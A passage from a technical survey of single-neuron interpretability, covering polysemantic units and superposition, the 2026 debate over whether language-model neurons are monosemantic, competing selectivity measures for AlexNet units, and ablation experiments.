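Units also match more than one concept. Fong and Vedaldi, in *Supplementary Materials for ‘Net2Vec’*, list 13 fifth-layer units with an IoU above 0.15 for several concepts each. Four of them are:

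| Unit | Concepts and IoU |
|---|---|
| 32 | Swimming pool 0.31, aquarium 0.26, pool table 0.26 |
| 55 | Tunnel 0.21, washing machine 0.18 |
| 66 | Sheep 0.21, horse 0.21, cow 0.20 |
| 248 | Labyrinth 0.28, swirly 0.18, bicycle 0.18, steering wheel 0.15, paisley 0.15 |

Some of these mixtures make sense. Unit 66 seems to respond to the torsos of farm animals and unit 248 to round, swirling patterns, although Broden has no single label for either. Keeping only the top label would make unit 66 look like a sheep detector and hide its apparent response to other farm animals.

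One unit outlines trains at least as well as any other in the layer, but the first image labelled as containing a train ranks 27th among the images that activate it most strongly. A person naming the unit from a small gallery of its top images would have called it something else.

### Why a unit may respond to unrelated things

Fong and Vedaldi argue that a layer usually has far fewer units than there are concepts a network may need. AlexNet's fifth layer has 256 units, while the Broden dataset alone has 1,197 concepts. The network may not represent all of those, but if it represents more than 256, they can't each have their own unit.

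Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) cites a well-known example, a unit in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly.

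Suppose that two units have to represent five concepts. The concepts can be five directions in a plane, 72° apart, in the order lamp, bed, chair, table, window. To read off a concept, a later layer multiplies the activations by that concept's direction and adds up the products:

| Present | Lamp | Bed | Chair | Table | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
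| Lamp and chair | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With only a lamp present, the lamp has by far the highest value, and a threshold of 0.5 gives the right answer. With a lamp and a chair, the same threshold falsely indicates a bed. The scheme works only if the concepts rarely occur together, which is why accounts of superposition refer to sparse features. If the first unit's axis points along "lamp", that unit also responds to beds and windows, so it is polysemantic.

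Overlap is less of a problem in larger layers. Two random directions in 256 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/16 in magnitude, compared with 0.31 for neighbouring concepts in the example. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, Anthropic tested the idea on a tiny network that had to store 400 features with 30 neurons. The network stored more features as they became rarer.

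A polysemantic unit isn't proof of superposition, though. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other possible causes. In one, a layer has no more concepts than units, but the concepts don't line up with the axes. A rotation produces this misalignment. If a layer has one perfect lamp unit and one perfect bed unit, turning the axes by 45° makes both units respond to both objects, although the concepts still don't overlap and another rotation would give each object its own unit again.

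Principal components are a rotation of this kind, but one determined by the data. The first component is the direction in which a layer's activations vary most, the second is the direction perpendicular to the first in which they vary most, and so on. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) compares principal components with single units in the ImageNet-trained AlexNet, and reports that the components gave explanations that were more complete and easier for people to understand. A well-chosen rotation may therefore make AlexNet easier to interpret, even though a random one makes it harder.

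### The renewed case for single neurons in language models

Polysemantic units led many researchers to give up on single neurons in language models and train sparse autoencoders to find better directions. Several 2026 studies of the neurons in MLP blocks argue that this was premature. An MLP neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a non-linear function to get its activation, a. The neuron also has a fixed list of output weights, w, and adds a·w to the vector that the model carries from layer to layer for each token.

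Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that these neurons are as sparse a set of features as a sparse autoencoder's. They used this to trace how a model produces an output through its neurons, without training a second network.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) reconsiders the best-known evidence for superposition, a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to be spread over unrelated dog units. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped to find this evidence but now thinks the team misread it, because no later unit recovers the car feature from that combination of dog units.

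In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that does one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two poles with one job each. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Both the models and the tools have changed since then, so we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed to the difference.

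The 90% figure also depends on what one treats as a single function and how weak an activation can be and still count. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and steam engines, which Cammarata would call related offshoots. By the stricter standard of precision and recall, a Titanic detector's responses to steam engines are false positives. Cammarata acknowledges these choices and advises against treating the percentage as precise.

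Cammarata thinks many apparent mixtures come from neurons extending their range step by step during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it had two unrelated meanings.

Cammarata also trained new versions of InceptionV1. Almost none of the units in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after Cammarata changed the architecture and kept the model's size and training data the same. If superposition resulted only from having too few units, changing the architecture alone shouldn't have had such a large effect. Smaller versions were also easy to interpret, but their units covered broader categories, such as one unit for many kinds of car. These results are the essay's most direct evidence against superposition as an explanation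 for image networks, though they depend on what Cammarata counts as easy to interpret.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has many groups of neurons, called experts, and uses only some of them for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The researchers also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, another model could tell passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. A description that is too broad can pass this test fairly easily, since "ships" would separate passages about the Titanic from random text almost as well as "the Titanic" would. In a harder test, the researchers replaced a neuron's activation with one simulated token by token from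 its description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

### Judging a neuron by its output

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in a prompt about a password-cracking tool and in another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The answers are John the Ripper and John, and in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". The link is hard to see without knowing the answers, and an automatic description based on the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention the name.

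In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This differs from Cammarata's 90% claim because it concerns what a neuron adds on a single occasion, so a neuron could contribute different concepts on different occasions and still be consistent with the result. The result also doesn't make the John neuron a good detector in the sense used for lamp units, because as a detector of password tools it gives a false alarm on the prompt about the Gospel's author.

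Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of these represented something related to the fact. The code is still distributed, but its parts are interpretable, much like the object units that together represent a scene in Zhou and colleagues' account.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* used neurons to detect harmful text without any labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Net2Vec's combinations of units similarly outperformed single units in AlexNet.

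### Replies and contrary findings

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, challenges the idea that neurons are sparse. The post reports how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if their prediction error may rise by at most 2.9%, the figure from Tigges and colleagues. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. The number also rose with size in three other families, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1.

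The post also points out that Tigges and colleagues left one always-active group of neurons untouched. Counting that group, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. None of this contradicts the claim that most neurons have one main function, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. But explaining one prediction of a large model may require reading hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if each one is clear.

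*Neurons Speak in Ranges*, also from 2026, disagrees more directly. It reports that even the neurons most strongly associated with a concept consistently respond to other concepts too, across several language models and data sets. Different concepts tended to produce activations of different sizes, with little overlap between the ranges, so a neuron might have one clear meaning when it is highly active and another at moderate levels. This would partly explain the disagreement, since Cammarata's estimate gives most weight to strong activations. Network Dissection's horse unit, which matched "brown" at looser thresholds, is a similar case.

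## The same units judged by several measures

Researchers disagreed over which responses of AlexNet's units should count before they had the same disagreement about neurons in language models. Gale and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had reached different conclusions about single units partly because they used different measures, so they applied several measures to the same units.

They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet and kept the 721,536 it classified correctly. They recorded a random selection of units: 233 of the 256 in the fifth layer, 2,738 of the 4,096 in the sixth and 2,239 of the 4,096 in the seventh. For each unit, they looked for the best match among ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Leaving out the misclassified photographs probably made the units look slightly better, since the network may have misclassified some of them because the right units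 didn't respond.

### The measures

- Precision is the largest share of a unit's 60 strongest images that belongs to one category. Zhou and colleagues had let workers choose the name, so this version is stricter. A unit that responds to dogs of every breed would score badly, because ImageNet has no single category for dogs.
- Class-conditional mean activation selectivity (CCMAS) compares a unit's average activation on one category, μ_A, with its average on all other images, μ_¬A:

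CCMAS = (μ_A − μ_¬A) / (μ_A + μ_¬A)

- Recall at perfect precision is the share of a category's images that activate the unit more strongly than any image from outside the category. A score of 1 is what Gale and colleagues call a grandmother cell.
- Informedness is recall + specificity − 1, where specificity is the share of other images that stay below the threshold. This equals the recall minus the false-alarm rate, which is the share of other images above the threshold. Maximum informedness is the highest value over all categories and thresholds. It is 1 for a perfect unit and close to 0 for one that responds at random.

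Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) adapted CCMAS from neuroscience to study what happens when units are removed, in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They warned that it isn't a perfect measure of information, because a unit that carries a little information about every category scores low. The score can also be misleadingly high. A unit that responds to one lamp photograph in a thousand and to nothing else has a CCMAS of 1 for lamps, although its recall is 0.1%.

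### The monarch butterfly unit

Unit 1199 in the sixth layer shows how far the measures can diverge. Of the 60 images that activate it most strongly, 59 show monarch butterflies, which gives a precision of 0.98. Its CCMAS is 0.92. The unit would count as a butterfly detector under Zhou and colleagues' 75% threshold.

But the 59 are only 4.8% of the 1,241 monarchs among the 721,536 photographs. The unit's activation on monarchs ranges from 0 to 95, with an average of 39.2, and 72 monarchs don't activate it at all. A CCMAS of 0.92 implies that its average activation on all other images is about 1.6. That average is low mainly because the unit's activation is exactly zero for about 597,000 images. Around 124,000 images of other things activate it, roughly 100 for every monarch.

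The 4.8% is weaker evidence than it looks, because even a perfect monarch unit would have only 60 monarchs in its top 60 images, and 60 out of 1,241 is also 4.8%. Recall at perfect precision has no such limit, and it was low for every unit. The highest value was 0.08, for unit 255 in the seventh layer, another monarch unit with a precision of 0.97. A single mislabelled photograph could lower this score a lot, but recall was also low when Gale and colleagues allowed 5% of the images above the threshold to be wrong.

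The measures also gave conflicting results across whole layers. In the seventh layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units had a CCMAS above 0.9, meaning their average activation on one category was more than 19 times their average on everything else. Only 14 had a precision above 0.9, and none came close to perfectly separating a category from the others. Gale and colleagues concluded that precision and CCMAS are misleading and that networks like AlexNet don't learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

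### False alarms when butterflies are rare

Unit 3290, which also responds to monarchs, has the highest maximum informedness of any unit, 0.91. Gale and colleagues report that its false-alarm rate at the best threshold is over 99%, and that no unit's rate is below 96%.

The paper explains this figure as the share of images above the threshold that aren't monarchs, which is 1 minus the precision. It can't be the false-alarm rate as the paper defines it. Informedness is recall minus the false-alarm rate, and recall can't exceed 1, so an informedness of 0.91 means that at most 9% of non-monarch images are above the threshold.

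That share is high because monarchs make up only 0.17% of the photographs. If the unit detects all 1,241 monarchs and also responds to 9% of the other 720,295 images, it produces about 64,800 false alarms, which make up 98.1% of the images above the threshold. This is the highest share possible with an informedness of 0.91, so "over 99%" is slightly too high even on this reading. With equal numbers of monarchs and other images, the same response rates would give a precision of 92%.

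The choice of threshold adds to the problem. Missing one monarch lowers informedness by 1/1,241, while one false alarm lowers it by only 1/720,295. Avoiding one miss therefore raises informedness even if it adds up to 580 false alarms, which favours a low threshold with many false alarms.

Gale and colleagues are still right that unit 3290 couldn't identify monarchs on its own. AlexNet has to choose among 1,000 categories, so the rarity of monarchs is part of its task. But their numerical results mostly describe very strict thresholds, where recall is poor, or the lenient one that maximises informedness, where precision is poor. None of their summary scores directly measures whether recall and precision both exceed one half at some threshold, which is the looser standard they mention. Average precision, which Agrawal and colleagues had used, would at least have covered the thresholds in between.

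The result also depends on which label the unit is judged against. ImageNet has several categories of butterfly besides the monarch, and a unit that responded to all butterflies would be a poor monarch detector but might be a good butterfly detector.

### The best bus units from Network Dissection

Gale and colleagues also tested units that Network Dissection had labelled as detectors. They chose the unit with the highest IoU for "bus" in each of three networks and recorded its activation on ImageNet photographs, where school buses, trolleybuses and minibuses are separate categories:

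| Network and training images | Precision | CCMAS | Average on buses | Average on other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.00 | 0.52 | 72.5 | 22.8 |
| GoogLeNet, scenes | 0.27 | 0.55 | 41.0 | 11.8 |
| VGG-16, scenes | 0.53 | 0.82 | 157.6 | 15.2 |

All three units respond more strongly to buses on average, but none reaches a precision of 0.75. Gale and colleagues conclude that it is wrong to call them bus detectors.

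However, Network Dissection compares a unit's active region with the outline of a bus, while ImageNet gives each photograph one label. If a photograph labelled "traffic light" has a bus in the background, a response to the bus counts as a false alarm on ImageNet but would count as a hit if the bus were outlined. A precision of 0.53 is also far above chance, since only about three photographs in a thousand have a bus label.

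Unlabelled buses are a less convincing explanation for the first unit, because none of the 60 images that activate it most strongly contains a labelled bus. "Bus" doesn't seem to be a good name for this unit. It could still get that label because an IoU of 0.04 requires little precision or recall.

Bau and colleagues, who developed Network Dissection, don't cite this criticism in their 2020 paper, which appeared a few months later. But they ran a similar test there on the aeroplane unit, which reached a balanced accuracy of 85.6% on ImageNet. Balanced accuracy is (informedness + 1)/2, so the unit's informedness is 0.71, lower than the 0.82 of butterfly unit 1199.

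Only two of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are aeroplanes. If the aeroplane unit's activation is below its threshold on 14.4% of aeroplane images and above it on 14.4% of other images, about 99% of the ImageNet images above the threshold show something else. Bau and colleagues plotted the unit's activations on 1,000 images with aeroplanes and 1,000 without. At the same error rates, about 86% of the images above the threshold in that sample would show aeroplanes.

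The two teams therefore found units of similar quality but disagreed about whether to call them detectors. Gale and colleagues acknowledge that the disagreement is partly about terminology, but they think "object detector" implies more than 8% recall at perfect precision. They describe unit 1199 as responding to unknown features that are more common in monarchs than in other categories. This description fits the evidence better than "monarch detector", though it understates how well the unit separates monarchs from most other images.

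### What people saw in synthesised images

Gale and colleagues also tested whether people would recognise an object in images that a generator network had produced to excite a unit. They made 100 such images for each unit and showed them together to five or six paid volunteers. The volunteers said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common and, if so, named it. A shared colour, shape or texture didn't count.

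| Layer | "Yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth | 21.7% | 4.3% |
| Sixth | 21.0% | 3.1% |
| Output | 71.2% | 59.3% |

Fewer than 5% of the hidden units gave consistently recognisable images. Even for these, the name people chose often didn't match the photographs that activated the unit. The name matched the category of the photograph that activated the unit most strongly for 34% of the recognisable units in the fifth layer and 23% in the sixth, compared with 95% in the output layer. People called one fifth-layer unit "dogs", and the photograph that activated it most strongly was of a flat-coated retriever, but the category with the highest average activation was "monitor".

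The method may partly explain the low figures for hidden units. About 41% of output units also failed to reach 80%, although each has a known category, so synthesised images do not always show what a unit represents. The question also excluded the many units that respond to textures or colours, which Zhou and colleagues' workers had been free to name.

### Four measures of face selectivity

Measures from neuroscience disagree in a similar way. *Selective Is Selective, or Not?* (Lado and Dobs, 2025) compared four of them on a VGG-16 network trained to recognise both faces and objects. One was a face selectivity index, which selects units that respond at least twice as strongly to faces as to other things. Another, d′, divides the difference between a unit's average responses to faces and to other things by the typical spread of those responses. The other two were statistical tests of whether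 a unit's responses to faces are reliably stronger.

When Lado and Dobs treated each position in an activation map separately, the face selectivity index classed up to 20% of positions in a layer as face-selective, while no other measure classed more than 3%. When they reduced each map to one number, d′ selected the most, up to 35% of the units. Some of these differences come from the cut-offs, which researchers have to choose for each measure. But the measures also ranked the units differently, and none of the rankings correlated well with how much face recognition suffered when Lado and Dobs removed each unit (the strongest correlation had a magnitude of 0.29).

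The choice of measure had much less effect on the accuracy of a linear classifier. Lado and Dobs used each of the four measures to select 96 units from the last convolutional layer, then trained a classifier on each set to tell 100 people apart. Accuracy was similar for all four. A group of units can therefore contain useful information about faces even if researchers disagree about which of them are face units.

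### Testing the measures themselves

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures for judging a unit's label with the check described earlier, deleting half of a correct label's positive examples or adding as many wrong ones. They did this for units in vision and language models and counted how often the score fell by a noticeable amount. Some of the results, in per cent of units, were:

| Measure | Score fell after deleting labels | Score fell after adding labels |
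|---|---|---|
| Precision on the strongest inputs | 98.7 | 0.0 |
| Recall | 45.7 | 99.8 |
| Accuracy | 23.8 | 70.4 |
| Balanced accuracy | 64.2 | 99.5 |
| AUROC | 52.8 | 100.0 |
| Difference in average activation | 59.8 | 99.3 |
| AP | 99.2 | 95.6 |
| IoU | 93.6 | 99.8 |
| Correlation | 99.4 | 99.9 |

A measure passed if the score fell for more than 90% of units in every test, including tests on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. IoU, F1 and correlation passed. AP, with inputs ranked by the unit's activation, failed only in a simulation where half of all inputs contained the concept. Most failures came from rare concepts.

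For example, suppose a unit responds to all 1,241 monarch images and no others, and someone then deletes the label from half of them. Its recall stays at 1, because it still responds to every labelled image. The 620 or so unlabelled monarchs now count as false alarms, but they are only 0.09% of the images without the label, so informedness falls only from 1 to 0.9991. IoU falls from 1 to about 0.5. Informedness therefore hardly distinguishes "monarch" from a label that covers only half of the monarchs.

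The difference in average activation, the numerator of CCMAS, fails for the same reason. The average on the labelled images stays the same, and a few hundred extra responses barely change the average over the other 720,000 images. Precision has the opposite weakness, since it doesn't penalise labels that are too broad. Gale and colleagues were right to distrust precision, but informedness, one of the measures they used instead, fails the check too.

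A measure that is insensitive to missing labels can also be useful when the labels really are incomplete. Oikarinen and colleagues make this point about tests with generated images, which treat all other images as negative examples even though some contain the concept. Similarly, ImageNet's unlabelled buses would affect a bus unit's precision much more than its informedness.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested whether each measure scored correct labels above wrong ones, using units with known concepts, mostly in output layers. Correlation did best, with 0.88 out of a possible 1. IoU and balanced accuracy both reached 0.81, although balanced accuracy had failed the label check. Precision on the strongest inputs reached only 0.67. The researchers caution that hidden units may behave differently, and that passing the label check is necessary for a good measure but not sufficient.

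Correlation also works poorly when researchers choose the inputs badly. Several studies of language models calculate it on a sample in which half the inputs strongly activate the unit and half are random. With this sampling, the score fell for only 60.3% of units when Oikarinen and colleagues added wrong labels. If a concept occurs in 0.1% of inputs and an equal number are wrongly labeled as containing it, 25 random inputs have only about a 2.5% chance of including a wrongly labeled one, so the sample will usually contain no evidence that the label is too broad.

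*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes this problem in current methods that use language models to label an autoencoder's latents. Suppose a latent responds to "Tom" only after "Hello", and "Tom" never appears elsewhere in the data. The automatic description will probably be just "Tom", and it will get a perfect score because there are no counterexamples. In an informal check, the researchers had language models turn the descriptions of some latents into exact search patterns, then compared the matches with the latents' activations. About half of the descriptions had an F1 of at least 0.995, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. The paper suggests testing descriptions on more texts that seem to fit them but don't activate the latent, including artificial texts.

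## Experiments that remove units

Even a unit that detects lamps perfectly has little effect on the network's answer if later layers give its output almost no weight. Ablation tests whether those layers use the output. Researchers set the unit's output to zero for every image (at every position, if the unit produces a map), leave the rest of the network unchanged, and measure how much accuracy drops.

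### Selective units and average accuracy

*On the importance of single directions for generalization*, by Morcos and colleagues, tested whether networks depend more on selective units than on others. It used a small fully connected network trained on MNIST digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories), and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

The researchers first removed units cumulatively, in random order, and tracked the accuracy. Networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, the five that did best on new images also withstood the removals better than the five that did worst. Their intuition is that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity, so a random removal is more likely to damage a part it uses.

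They then removed units one at a time and compared each unit's class selectivity with the increase in the network's test error. Their selectivity index is the CCMAS for the class that activates the unit most. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and the increase in error was 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, though this came mostly from the early layers. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units increased the error no more than removing others.

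Morcos and colleagues concluded that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its importance and that highly selective units may even harm a network. They also warned that studying networks through such units could be misleading. But they measured selectivity for classes and said that their results might not carry over to selectivity for features, such as lamps. The two can differ a lot in a scene network, where a perfect lamp detector that responds equally in half of all scene categories has a class selectivity of only about one third.

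### Damage to particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, again removed units one at a time but measured accuracy on each class separately. They used AlexNet and an 18-layer ResNet, each trained once on ImageNet and once on 365 scene categories.

One fifth-layer unit in the scene-trained AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy by 50 points for waterfalls, and accuracy also fell for fountains and hot springs. For more than half of the fifth-layer units, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, although no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point.

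These findings are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues because a large loss in one class almost disappears in an average over many. Suppose a network has 100 classes with equally many test images, and researchers remove one of two units:

| | Waterfall unit | General edge unit |
|---|---|---|
| Loss for waterfalls | 40 points | 1 point |
| Loss for each of the other 99 classes | 0 | 1 point |
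| Average loss | 0.4 points | 1 point |

The edge unit is two and a half times as important as the waterfall unit when judged by the average, even though removing the waterfall unit nearly ruins one class. With 365 classes, even the real 50-point loss for waterfalls lowers the average by only 0.14 points. Removing the bed unit lowers the average by 0.2 points, or about 73 points summed over all classes, and youth hostels and bedrooms account for 38 of them.

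Zhou and colleagues found that removing a more class-selective unit from the scene network tended to reduce overall accuracy less, but to reduce accuracy more in the class that the unit affected most. Higher IoU with a concept was also associated with larger losses in the worst-hit class, though less strongly than class selectivity was.

The drop in accuracy for the worst-hit class overstates a unit's typical effect, because among hundreds of classes, some will have a few more misclassified images by chance. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole result. In a control experiment, the researchers rotated the layer at random, removed one of the new directions and rotated back. This reduced accuracy on the worst-hit classes less than removing a real unit did.

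The labels also helped predict which class a unit's removal would hurt most. The researchers trained a classifier on three copies of the scene network to make this prediction from the unit's IoU with each concept. On two other copies, it picked the right class out of 365 for 38.7% of units.

### What a network needs to recognise a ski resort

In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues removed units from the last convolutional layer, which has 512 units, of a VGG-16 trained to classify scenes. For each scene category, they ranked the units by how much removing each one alone hurt the network's performance. They used training images for the ranking and other images to measure the effects of removing groups of units.

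The four most important units for ski resorts detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows how well the network could tell ski resorts from all other scenes, where guessing gives 50%, and how often it chose the right one of all 365 categories, where guessing gives 0.27%:

| Units removed | Ski resort or not | All 365 categories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
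| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

For ski resorts, four of the 512 units account for more than half of the network's accuracy above chance, and 20 account for nearly all of it. The network still recognises most ski resorts when the other 492 are removed. Results for the other categories were similar. Removing the 20 most important units for a category left an average accuracy of 53.0% on that category, while removing the other 492 instead lowered average accuracy by only 3.6 points.

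Removing the 20 units must also have lowered accuracy on scenes other than ski resorts, because overall accuracy fell by 0.7 points, and losing one of the 365 categories completely can lower it by at most 0.27. An effect on other scenes is expected if they also contain snow, trees or houses.

Bau and colleagues then counted how many categories each unit was among the four most important for. Units that were important for many categories had a higher IoU with their best-matching concept than units that were important for one or none. This makes sense if a nameable thing such as snow helps the network recognise several kinds of scene. But some of the relationship could come from barely active units, which would match no concept well and also have little effect when removed.

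### Choosing units by their labels

In the ski resort experiment, researchers first found the units whose removal caused damage and then looked up their labels. The results show that important units often have sensible labels, but not that a unit with a given label does what the label suggests. To test that, researchers have to choose units by label and then remove them.

Bau and colleagues removed units from a network that generates pictures of churches by setting to zero the 20 units in one layer with the highest IoU for trees. The area covered by trees fell by 53.3%, while the buildings stayed as they were, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. Since almost half of the tree area remained, other units must also contribute to drawing trees. When they switched on 20 door units instead, doors appeared on buildings but hardly ever in the sky or on trees, so the effect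 of a door unit depends on the surrounding part of the picture.

In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) trained an AlexNet without labels to distinguish each photograph from every other, then found units that respond selectively to faces, bodies, scenes or written words. To measure recognition, they trained a linear classifier for ImageNet's categories on the finished network. They then set each group of units to zero throughout the network.

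Removing the face units lowered accuracy by an average of 53.2 points in the ten categories they affected most (an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the top five). Removing the scene units instead raised accuracy in those categories by 2.4 points. The researchers selected the categories using one set of images and measured the changes in accuracy on another. Removing equal numbers of random units produced no comparable differences between categories.

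ImageNet has no category for faces. The categories that lost the most accuracy when the face units were removed included several breeds of dog, as well as seat belts and cradles, whose photographs often contain people. Prince and colleagues had found these units by comparing faces with other pictures, so the name fits that test but doesn't describe everything the network uses the units for. Removing a group of units also tended to reduce accuracy more for the categories that activated it more strongly, with an average correlation of −0.57 between activation and the change in accuracy.

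Work from 2025 and 2026 finds similar effects in newer networks:

- *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) reports that removing groups of units linked to a concept lowered the accuracy of vision transformers, a newer type of image network, by 33.85 points. Removing as many random units lowered it by 0.81.
- In an audio network, *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) identifies 26 neurons shared by classical music and jazz. Setting them to zero affected the recognition of musical genres, while removing random neurons had no effect.
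- AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, suppressed the most face-selective 10% of units in the vision part of a model that handles images, sound and text. Its ability to identify faces fell almost to zero, but its accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects was largely preserved.

AlKhamissi and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount from each unit's activations instead of setting them to zero. The amount was the difference between the unit's average activation on faces and its average on other things. If a unit averages 5 on faces and 1 on other things, subtracting 4 lowers its activation on a typical face to 1, the same as for a typical object before the change. But it also lowers the activation on a typical object from 1 to −3, a value the unit might never produce without the intervention. The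 result shows that these units can control whether the model identifies a face, but the intervention is stronger than simply removing them.

Random units are also an easy comparison, because many of them have little effect on anything. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, made a harder one in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They compared units chosen by their activations with units chosen by their contributions to the output. In its simplest form, the contribution of a unit with activation h to an output y is

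contribution = h × ∂y/∂h

where ∂y/∂h is how fast the output changes with the activation. A unit with an activation of 10 and a rate of −0.2 contributes −2, so it is highly active but lowers the score. Melander and colleagues used a refined version that averages the rate over several steps, and grouped units that tend to contribute together. Choosing units from these groups let them eliminate the recognition of a class with fewer removals than choosing from groups based on activation. Activation is therefore some guide to a unit's importance, but contribution is a better one.

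### Training networks with less selective units

Ablation shows what happens when a network loses a unit that was present throughout its training. It can't show whether the network needed to learn such a unit in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, approached this by changing the training objective:

loss = cross-entropy − α × (average class selectivity of the units)

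Training minimises the loss, so a negative α discourages selective units and a positive α encourages them. The researchers trained 20 copies of each network for every setting.

An 18-layer ResNet trained normally on a smaller version of ImageNet had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. With α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. Accuracy returned to about its original level when selectivity reached 0.12, and declined as selectivity fell further. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting tested, and α = 5 reduced it to about 25%. On CIFAR-10, a 20-layer ResNet could lose almost all of its selectivity with a drop in accuracy of about 2 points.

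A network could have lowered the penalty by rotating its activations, so that single units became less selective while combinations of units stayed selective. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the weighted combinations with the highest class selectivity. The selectivity of these combinations also fell as the penalty increased, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. Those layers are close to the output, which has to separate the classes.

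These results are strong evidence that an image network doesn't need highly class-selective units to work well. A network can come to rely on a solution it could have done without, so the results are compatible with the finding that an ordinary network depends on its bed unit to recognize bedrooms. The penalty applied to selectivity for classes, so the results leave open whether a scene network could do equally well without units for objects such as beds or lamps.

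The importance of selective units may also change during training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that removing them does the most damage early in training, except in the last group of layers, where they remain important throughout.

### Redundant units and units that work together

Removing a unit may have little effect even when its information is important, because another unit may carry the same information. Suppose two units each have an activation of 1 when a lamp is present and 0 otherwise, and the next layer detects a lamp if their sum exceeds 0.5. Removing either unit alone doesn't change the network's output, but removing both makes it miss every lamp.

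Some evidence suggests that redundancy among units affects real experiments. According to Leavitt and Morcos, *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) confirms that selectivity matters little when units are removed individually, but its cumulative removals suggest that selectivity is beneficial. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also finds features that several units represent redundantly. In the scene-trained AlexNet, Zhou and colleagues found that removing the five most damaging units for a class lowered accuracy on that class by 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40.

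Researchers can deliberately train a network to be more redundant. When Zhou and colleagues switched off a random half of the fifth-layer units at each training step, removing any one of those units after training reduced accuracy much less on the class it affected most. The layer also had far fewer interpretable units, as measured by Network Dissection, and the network's accuracy was 2 points lower. But removing a single unit from the fourth layer did more damage than in a network trained without this step.

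A unit can also matter only in combination with others. In the earlier example where the answer is "yes" when exactly one of units A and B is on, A is on equally often for both answers, so it has no selectivity. But if A is fixed at zero, the network gets only two of the four cases right, no better than guessing. Ablation would therefore find A, which a search for selective units would miss.

### Why zero may not mean "nothing"

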